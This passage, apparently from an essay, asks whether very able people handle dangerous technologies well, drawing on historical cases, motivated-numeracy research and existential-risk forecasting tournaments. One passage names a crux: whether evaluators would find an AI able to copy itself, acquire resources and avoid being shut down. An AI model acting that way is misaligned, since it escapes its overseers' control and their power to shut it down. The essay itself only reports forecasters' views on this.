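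People had to devise those trade rules, so intelligence helped with coordination as well as with chemistry. This strongly supports the weak claim. It also gives the strong claim some support, because able people built the institution they needed rather than waiting for one. But conditions were unusually favorable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and no military leader believed that his country's survival depended on CFCs.

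They were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He said that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its products, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

### From Asilomar to mirror life

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists were alarmed at what might happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. In 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

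In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety measures that grew stricter with the estimated danger. They left a few experiments off limits. The following year the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of America's biological research, turned these decisions into rules for everyone who took its money. Regulators relaxed the rules over time as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

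Scientists at Asilomar limited their own work partly because their understanding of the risks outweighed their self-interest. But the pause was short and delayed everybody equally, so nobody lost much ground to a rival. Many of those present also thought that if they didn't regulate themselves, politicians would. Since the experiments turned out to be fairly safe, we can't tell whether the restrictions prevented any disaster.

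The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was already setting up Biopreparat to use the same science for weapons. Asilomar's recommendations could restrain scientists who published openly and needed grants, but not those working in a secret laboratory funded by the military.

The closest recent parallel is the warning against mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would contain the opposite forms. Immune systems might largely fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants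 across the world. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Several of these scientists had been interested in making mirror cells, and at least one, Kate Adamala, had given up her project.

They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Scientists have since tried to agree on where research should stop, at meetings in 2025 that included a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar and others in Paris and Manchester. It is hard to decide how to treat individual mirror molecules, which are harmless in themselves and might make long-lasting drugs, but would also be steps towards a mirror cell. Some chemists who work on them object to tight limits. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror life, but neither this recommendation nor the scientists' statements are binding. Into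 2026, restraint still depended mainly on voluntary promises and on funders refusing to pay for the research.

### How much can four cases show?

| Case | Who saw the danger | Who gained from going on | What could bind them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | The government's leading scientific advisers | Each government, if it feared that the other would get the bomb first | The president within the United States, and nothing across both countries | Both countries built it |
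| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Scientists and officials inside the programme | The military, and biologists who needed money and laboratories | A treaty without inspections | The programme grew for nearly two decades |
| Ozone depletion, 1974–87 | Academic chemists, then Antarctic researchers | CFC manufacturers, until they could sell substitutes | National laws, then a treaty backed by trade restrictions | Countries phased out nearly all CFCs |
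| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | The biologists doing the work | The same biologists, through discoveries and careers | Colleagues' opinion, then conditions on grants | A pause, then work under safety rules |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists in the field and outside it | Few people so far, perhaps drug developers later | Promises and funders' decisions | Still open |

The four cases are enough to refute any universal rule about very able people and dangerous technologies, because a single clear exception disproves such a rule, however it was found. Very able people don't always restrain a dangerous technology, since Ovchinnikov promoted one. Nor do they always make matters worse, because without Molina and Rowland people would have unknowingly gone on destroying the ozone layer for longer.

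Very able people were involved in every case, so their ability can't explain why some went well and others badly. The most useful comparison is between the biologists at Asilomar and those in Biopreparat, who had the same new science in the same decade. The Asilomar biologists accepted limits, while those in Biopreparat expanded a weapons programme. The two groups differed in who paid them, what they could say openly and what would happen to them if they refused. They also differed in what they believed about foreign enemies, and two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

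Because every case involved able people, the comparison also can't show what would have happened with less able or more able ones. Ability may have been necessary for the successes but not sufficient. To measure its effect, we would need cases that differed only in the intelligence of the people facing the hazard, and history doesn't provide any.

The table's pattern, in which restraint follows when an institution can bind those who gain, could also easily be a coincidence. If restraint were a coin toss in each of the four settled cases, any one explanation would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. Someone who considered five unrelated explanations would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one that matched them all. The explanations overlap in practice, too. The ozone case had both affordable substitutes and an enforceable treaty, so we can't tell from it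 whether the treaty would have worked without the substitutes.

The even split between successes and failures also depends on the choice of cases. These four are famous and well documented. Adding Exxon, whose scientists accurately projected global warming while the company publicly cast doubt on it, would make the record look worse. Adding hazards that engineers dealt with quietly would make it look better, but less has been written about those. None of the four could have included human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it.

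Mirror life may eventually provide a fairer test, because people can make predictions before they know the outcome. If understanding the danger is enough, scientists should keep refusing to make mirror bacteria even when someone could profit from them. If institutions matter more, that restraint should weaken as soon as a company or an army has a reason to make the bacteria, unless governments have made binding rules by then.

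## Do better reasoners judge hazards with less bias?

Psychologists can isolate the effect of intelligence better than historians can, because they can give the same evidence to people with different test scores. Many of their studies concern myside bias, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side. For example, someone who dislikes nuclear power may search for mistakes in a study that finds it safe, but accept a study that finds it dangerous after reading only the summary.

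Skill in reasoning could reduce this bias, because skilled readers can spot weak evidence for either side. But it could also strengthen it, because skilled readers are better at finding fault with studies whose conclusions they dislike. If skill mostly strengthens the bias, greater intelligence might help people estimate risks while making it harder for them to agree.

### Where educated people disagree most

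Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, surveyed about 1,500 American adults on how much risk climate change poses, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, or skill with numbers. The highest scorers worried very slightly less on average, though they should have worried most if people worry too little about climate change because they don't understand the science. People who favoured equality and community worried more than people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, and this gap was widest among the highest scorers.

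Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in a national survey covering six subjects. They measured education by highest degree earned, science classes taken, and knowledge of general scientific facts. Beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with both politics and religion, and beliefs about climate change varied with politics alone. On all four subjects, the gaps were wider among more educated people. Drummond and Fischhoff found little polarisation over genetically modified food and nanotechnology at any level of education.

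Education seems to be associated with polarisation only on issues that are already politically contested. Better-educated Americans had not split along party lines over nanotechnology, a standard example of a possible existential risk.

Neither study shows that education causes the disagreement. People who follow politics closely may learn more science and also know better what their own side believes. A wider gap also doesn't mean that educated people are further from the truth on average. If education moves one group closer to the scientific view and doesn't change the other, the gap grows but the average belief becomes more accurate. Researchers needed an experiment with controlled evidence and a known right answer to find out whether people use their skill selectively.

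### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| People who did not | 107 | 21 |

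Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. In another version, the same numbers described cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Most people see that 223 is by far the largest number and conclude that the cream works. But the two groups differ in size, so one has to compare proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of the 128 who didn't, so those who used it did worse. By the same arithmetic, crime increased in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better.

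Two more versions had the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer, and each participant saw only one of the four. Overall, 59 per cent answered wrongly, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a great deal on the skin cream problem. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75 per cent chose the right answer on that problem, but only 57 per cent did on the handgun ban.

Liberal Democrats did better when the data supported the ban, and conservative Republicans did better when the data counted against it. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the right answer suited their politics. For people who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy.

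They think people began with a quick reading of the table. If it suited their politics, they accepted it and stopped. If it didn't, they looked harder, and the more numerate people were better at finding the right answer. When the quick, wrong reading suited their politics, more numerate people did little better than less numerate people.

The estimates are rough. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could easily have been as small as 4. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't mean numeracy made anybody less accurate. Here are some invented rates of success that produce the same two gaps:

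| Invented example | Correct when the answer is welcome | Correct when it is unwelcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate people | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| More numerate people | 80% | 35% | 57.5% |

In a town split evenly between the two parties, most of the less numerate residents would misread the table and most of the more numerate would read it correctly. A majority vote among the more numerate would therefore get the right answer, although they would be more divided along party lines than the less numerate. This division would matter most for a policy that needs both parties' support, as many long-lasting precautions do.

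Kahan and colleagues also argue that the bias makes sense for each person who has it. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends or work by holding an opinion their peers reject. This creates a collective-action problem, because each person gains by agreeing with their friends even though everybody would be better off if everybody followed the evidence. Greater intelligence might just make people better at pursuing their own interests. But Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts become signs of group loyalty like this. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

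### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Claims that the finding did not replicate appeared within months. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce it while testing a way to reduce bias. Kahan's research group replied in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) that the first question was whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. The group also argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans.

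Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, studied about 3,000 participants. They registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick the best-looking comparison afterwards. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, the replication found no general tendency for political bias to grow with numeracy. Others describe the result as mixed, but it did not clearly confirm the link with numeracy.

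Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) best answer the complaint about samples in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original study's numbers and gave each participant one of five political topics, including gun control, illegal immigration and taxation.

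People showed partisan bias, reading the table correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the less numerate half showed more bias than the more numerate half (19 points against 2), although this difference could have been due to chance.

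The result counts against motivated numeracy, but it also gives little support to the idea that ability removes bias. If numeracy had reduced political bias, the gap should have been smaller among the most numerate people, and across the five topics it wasn't. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) similarly found that numeracy neither increased nor reduced the influence of people's own attitudes, although more numerate people had less total bias, counting errors in both directions.

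Older research by Stanovich, West and Toplak, summarised in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), also suggests that the bias has little to do with test scores. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. More than three quarters thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on the university admission test were about as biased as the rest.

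Among other attempts to repeat the table experiment, Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent team that reproduced the finding, in Australia, six that failed, and three with mixed results. One of the six failures they count is *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the effect, but they did not find the most striking part of the original claim, greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Another is *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), which found no political bias in how 1,114 participants read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, although Americans were arguing fiercely about all three.

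In their own experiment, Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 paid online workers and found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by politics. The pattern appeared for both the ban and the cream when they instead sorted people by their earlier opinion of each, but they had not planned that analysis. The results call for caution because Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after 429 people had taken part. More numerate participants also did worse on one version of the skin-cream problem, which suggests something was odd about the sample or the task.

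The study's most useful finding may be that people interpreted the figures better when they saw them as coloured lines divided in proportion to the two outcomes. With the lines, 56 per cent chose the right answer, compared with 43 per cent with the table. The lines helped about as much with handguns as with skin cream. So presenting data differently can improve people's judgement without making them more intelligent, though it doesn't seem to reduce political bias in particular.

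### Bias or a sensible second look?

Even if the motivated numeracy pattern were reliable, it might not come from party loyalty. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) argue that it could also come from what people already believed before seeing the evidence. If a blood test finds no iron at all in an apparently healthy patient, the doctor will ask the laboratory to repeat it, but will probably accept a normal result without checking it. The doctor treats the two results differently because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake, not out of loyalty to a group.

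Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90 per cent sure that handgun bans reduce crime. They also know that their first glance at a table gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If the glance suggests that bans increase crime, and the study itself is reliable, the chance that they have read the table correctly is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21

or 21 per cent, so they should check. If the glance suggests that bans reduce crime, the chance is over 95 per cent and checking hardly seems worth the effort. More numerate people are likelier to find the right answer when they check. So if everyone checks only surprising results, the most numerate people will appear to be the most biased.

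In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured what Americans believed about partisan questions before and after giving them clues that were usually right but sometimes wrong. They then used probability theory to work out what each person should have concluded, given their starting belief, and compared this standard with the person's final belief. They found little sign that analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and these people's final beliefs were usually closer to that standard.

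Prior beliefs probably don't explain all of the bias. After accounting for them, Stagnaro and colleagues still found a gap of about 8 points between politically welcome and unwelcome answers. Prior beliefs can also come from political loyalty. Someone who has heard one party's view of guns for twenty years may weigh each new study honestly but still start from a biased position.

If people disagree only because they started from different beliefs, more evidence should bring them closer to agreement. Suppose one person is 90 per cent sure that a technology is dangerous and another thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If both see a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the technology is dangerous, and both weigh it correctly, their estimates will rise to 96 per cent and 25 per cent. After four independent pieces of such evidence, both will be at least 90 per cent sure. But if the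 technology doesn't exist yet, they may never get four, so two highly intelligent and fair people could go on disagreeing until it was too late.

### Seeing bias in other people

A person who knew they were biased could at least try to correct for it. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied whether more able people are better at noticing their own biases. The bias blind spot is the tendency to think that others are more biased than oneself. In the first of two studies, 482 university students read descriptions of common reasoning errors, including myside bias, and rated how likely they and the average student were to make each one.

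Most students thought they were less prone to the errors than other students. This blind spot was no smaller among students with higher scores, so intelligence didn't seem to bring self-knowledge. Where there was a difference, the blind spot tended to be slightly larger among the higher scorers.

High scorers who think they are less biased than average might be right. A commenter on *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post about a magazine report of the research, points out that West and colleagues themselves say people with higher cognitive ability are less prone to most biases. So the magazine was wrong to suggest that intelligence generally makes people more biased. But West and colleagues also checked whether people who claimed to be less biased made fewer errors, and generally found that they didn't.

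The blind spot would also make the unilateralist's curse harder to avoid. If a brilliant scientist is alone in favouring a dangerous experiment and thinks bias mostly affects other people, they may conclude that the rest of the group is wrong.

### Where ability clearly helps

Evidence from forecasting tournaments looks much more favorable to intelligence. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 possible events in world politics over two years. Each forecast was a probability, which the researchers scored once they knew the outcome. They also tested the volunteers' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge.

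Volunteers with higher fluid intelligence made more accurate forecasts. The correlation was modest, but the volunteers were well above average in intelligence, and a narrow range of scores usually makes a correlation look weaker. Political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy. How often volunteers updated their forecasts was a stronger predictor, though frequent updating may partly reflect the time and effort they were willing to spend.

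The researchers couldn't assign people to be more intelligent, so other traits that go with intelligence may explain part of the difference. But they did randomly assign people to different working conditions. Training in probability made forecasters more accurate, and so did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. We can therefore be more confident that training and teamwork caused better forecasts than that intelligence did.

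The tournament results differ from those of the political studies partly because the researchers measured different things. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy, and both they and Stagnaro and colleagues found that ability improves it. The disappointing results in the political studies concern whether ability reduces the difference between how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence, which the tournament wasn't designed to test.

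The settings also offer different feedback and rewards. Most questions in the tournament were settled within months, so overconfident forecasters could see their mistake and correct it. Higher scores brought recognition, and the best forecasters were named superforecasters. Someone arguing about gun control online gets no such correction, and their friends may approve of a confident mistake more than a justified doubt.

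Rewards can change what people say, even about partisan subjects. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered Americans small payments for answering questions about politics correctly and for admitting when they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, which suggests that some of it came from people cheering for their party rather than from sincere belief. But an organiser has to know the right answer to offer such payments.

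Group loyalty was also weaker in the tournament. An American had little reason to fear that a forecast about a foreign election would upset friends. Some questions touched on subjects that people cared about, but forecasters knew that the organisers would score them only against the outcome.

### Which of these settings do existential risks resemble?

Predicting an asteroid's path is similar to answering a question in a forecasting tournament, because astronomers can soon check their predictions and the path is not a partisan issue. There is little reason to expect greater intelligence to divide people over it.

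People get far less feedback on their judgements of most other existential risks. Suppose one expert thinks a type of disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. A hundred years without one would be 90 per cent likely if the first expert is right and 99 per cent likely if the second is. Someone who began by thinking the experts equally likely to be right should then give the second a 52 per cent chance of being right, so a century of experience would hardly help to settle the disagreement.

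A lack of feedback about a hazard doesn't always lead to political bias. Americans were not polarised over nanotechnology in the survey that Drummond and Fischhoff used, although hardly anybody could have checked a prediction about its long-term dangers. People can also stay divided when feedback is regular, as they have over climate change, which is measured every year. An existential risk could therefore lack reliable feedback without people's views on it becoming a sign of political loyalty, and this may be usual for dangers that most people have never heard of.

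Such a danger can quickly become political once governments propose to act on it. In the United States, arguments about the origin of COVID-19 have made some questions about laboratory safety partisan. Researchers can also face pressure from their peers, much like the pressure that Kahan and colleagues describe among ordinary citizens. They can lose respect in their field by taking a danger too seriously or not seriously enough.

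Forecasters can break some existential risks into smaller questions that, like tournament questions, will be settled soon. For example, they could predict how many laboratories will report an accidental infection this year, or whether a government will pass a law on DNA synthesis. If a forecaster got a hundred such questions right, that would be some reason to trust their judgement about pandemics. It would be much weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance of a pandemic killing everyone, because they would have had no practice at judging how a small accident becomes an unprecedented disaster.

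## Why do highly educated experts disagree about the risk of extinction?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid a group of specialists to debate superforecasters about the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. The specialists had spent years studying how a small accident might grow into an unprecedented disaster. Both groups were able and well informed and could earn money by forecasting well, but their estimates were still far apart at the end.

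### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week and pay of between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how accurate people were and how much they took part.

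Participants first made their forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally showed each team what the others had forecast. Participants voted for the teammates whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

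The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave figures for individual risks in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

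| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

On AI and nuclear war, the experts thought extinction was seven or eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes. For AI and nuclear war, the last column gives the median estimate of specialists in that danger, and there were only about ten nuclear specialists.

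The AI experts and the superforecasters still disagreed after months of argument. During that time, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The experts' estimate was therefore still about 8 times as high, down from 12. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this change, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time, which may have reassured the experts. He remembers exchanges in which an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

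Several participants later blamed the format. One, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback on a written forecast. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Did the worried forecast better?

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On those questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

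Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change in both fields, so their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on hydrogen.

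The Olympiad result was nearly four times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the other group's. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress should therefore raise the weight on the experts' view from 50 to 79 per cent, based on this result alone. The result is much weaker evidence about extinction, since people can agree on how fast AI will improve and disagree about what happens next. Among the tournament's participants, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of any long-term risk.

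Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change. The rule did well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. It would also do well on extinction, because it would correctly predict survival every year until extinction occurred.

### Two months on one question

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suspected that many tournament participants were new to most of the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also considering a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by having 22 people discuss only AI for eight weeks in the spring of 2023.

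Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. The organisers expected them to give more than a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

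The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how far apart typical experts are. But the study was a good test of whether patient argument could close such a gap, and the discussions hardly narrowed it.

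The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1 per cent, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A negative answer would make the concerned group less worried, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

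To estimate how much resolving a crux would narrow the disagreement, the researchers weighted each possible answer by how likely participants thought it was. The median pair, with one person from each group, had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to the METR question would reduce that gap to 21.5 points on average, or by about 5 per cent. A finding that would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten has little effect in this calculation because they were nearly certain it wouldn't happen.

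For both groups, another very informative question was whether their peers would change their minds. Relying on peers is sensible if they would do so only for a good reason. But if everyone waits for everyone else, the group could stay wrong for longer than any member would alone.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Nearly all participants expected AI to outperform people in most economically useful mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm included huge losses of population or well-being as well as extinction. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Anyone who expects this to take four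 more centuries can reasonably leave much of the preparation to later generations, who will know more.

### The split among leading AI scientists

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, did not. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent.

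The survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn about it. Ignorance can't explain the whole disagreement. LeCun has argued about these dangers in public for years, and the sceptics in the 2023 study could summarise the concerned group's arguments well without accepting them. As with Fermi and von Neumann in 1949, it is hard to believe that one side hadn't thought about it enough.

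### Why they start and stay apart

The most obvious cause of the disagreement is that humanity has never gone extinct. This would explain why experts agree on natural dangers. Scientists can use millions of years of evidence to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody can do the same for superhuman AI or an engineered plague.

Without past cases to compare against, it is hard to know what people mean when they give a small probability. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks, and their median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction from any cause by 2100. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true chances, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. When the researchers later removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the smallest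 remaining number. They may only have meant "very unlikely" each time. At the time of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters. They probably understand small probabilities better, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change their estimates a great deal.

People also disagree about which past events are relevant. The sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large mammals when humans, a cleverer animal, arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no calculation shows which one fits AI better. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, although the technical facts about these risks have little in common. This suggests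 that they disagree partly about how fragile civilisation is in general.

Standards of argument differ too. The concerned group was more willing to trust a chain of theoretical reasoning, whereas the sceptics wanted a demonstration. Small differences in trust multiply along a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes a catastrophe only if five things happen in turn. Someone who thinks each is 72 per cent likely, given the ones before, will put the chance of catastrophe at

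0.72⁵ = 0.19

or 19 per cent. Someone who thinks each is 26 per cent likely will arrive at 0.12 per cent. These are almost the final medians of the two groups in the 2023 study, and yet the two people are never more than 46 percentage points apart on any one step. They could have five calm, well-informed discussions, find that each disagreement was fairly ordinary, and still differ more than a hundredfold at the end.

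People who think extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to spend a career on it, so specialists may have been worried before they gained any special knowledge. The recruitment post appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, and 42 per cent of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter on the tournament's results also suggested that experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers must be unusually open to strange ideas. Selection may also affect the superforecasters, who earned their title on questions that were settled within a year or two, where forecasts of little change are usually right.

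Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This fits the research on motivated reasoning, but it doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong. Someone who correctly foresees a danger several decades away will also make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100.

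These causes overlap, and none of the studies measures how much each contributes. More intelligence wouldn't obviously remove any of them. For example, a more intelligent forecaster would still have no past human extinctions to count when estimating the risk.

### What a hundredfold disagreement proves

At the end of the 2023 study, the concerned group's median was about 167 times the sceptics'. Wherever the right estimate lies, at least one group must be a long way from it. The best case for both is that it lies at the point that is the same factor away from each, which is

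√(0.0012 × 0.20) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 per cent. Each group would then be wrong by a factor of 13. If the right estimate lies anywhere else, one of the groups is further off than that.

There may be no single right estimate, because the available evidence allows several reasonable ones. If equally reasonable people can defend estimates as far apart as 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, then reasoning well isn't enough to establish how large the danger is.

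This weakens the case that greater intelligence helps people estimate risks, the step where that case looked strongest in the asteroid example. Calculation is a much smaller part of estimating a danger that has no precedent.

Ability still helps. The tournament's participants were far more accurate on short-term questions than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy further, so having more able people and combining their judgement can both help. The studies compared able people with each other, so they can't show how much worse a less able group would have done, or whether a much more able one would have found the mistake. They show only that this much ability, together with money and months of discussion, was not enough.

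How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent chance, in a world of 8 billion people, amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths, enough to justify a lot of safety testing. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Karger hopes that people who disagree tenfold about a danger might still agree on sensible laws. But some decisions do depend on whose estimate is used. Matt Clancy's report *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered diseases. Its results differ greatly between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. A government deciding whether to speed up research would also have to choose which forecasts to rely on.

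### Very able people who ignore the danger

Most very able people have published no estimate of the risk of extinction. The commenter on tsvibt's second essay who counted about 11 million people with IQs above 145 thought it revealing that so few of them work on the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, one could suppose that they had never thought about AI, but the commenter argued that this explanation is no longer plausible. If strategic competence hardly grows with intelligence, enhancing intelligence would do little to improve humanity's poor strategic judgement and could easily create more and harder strategic problems.

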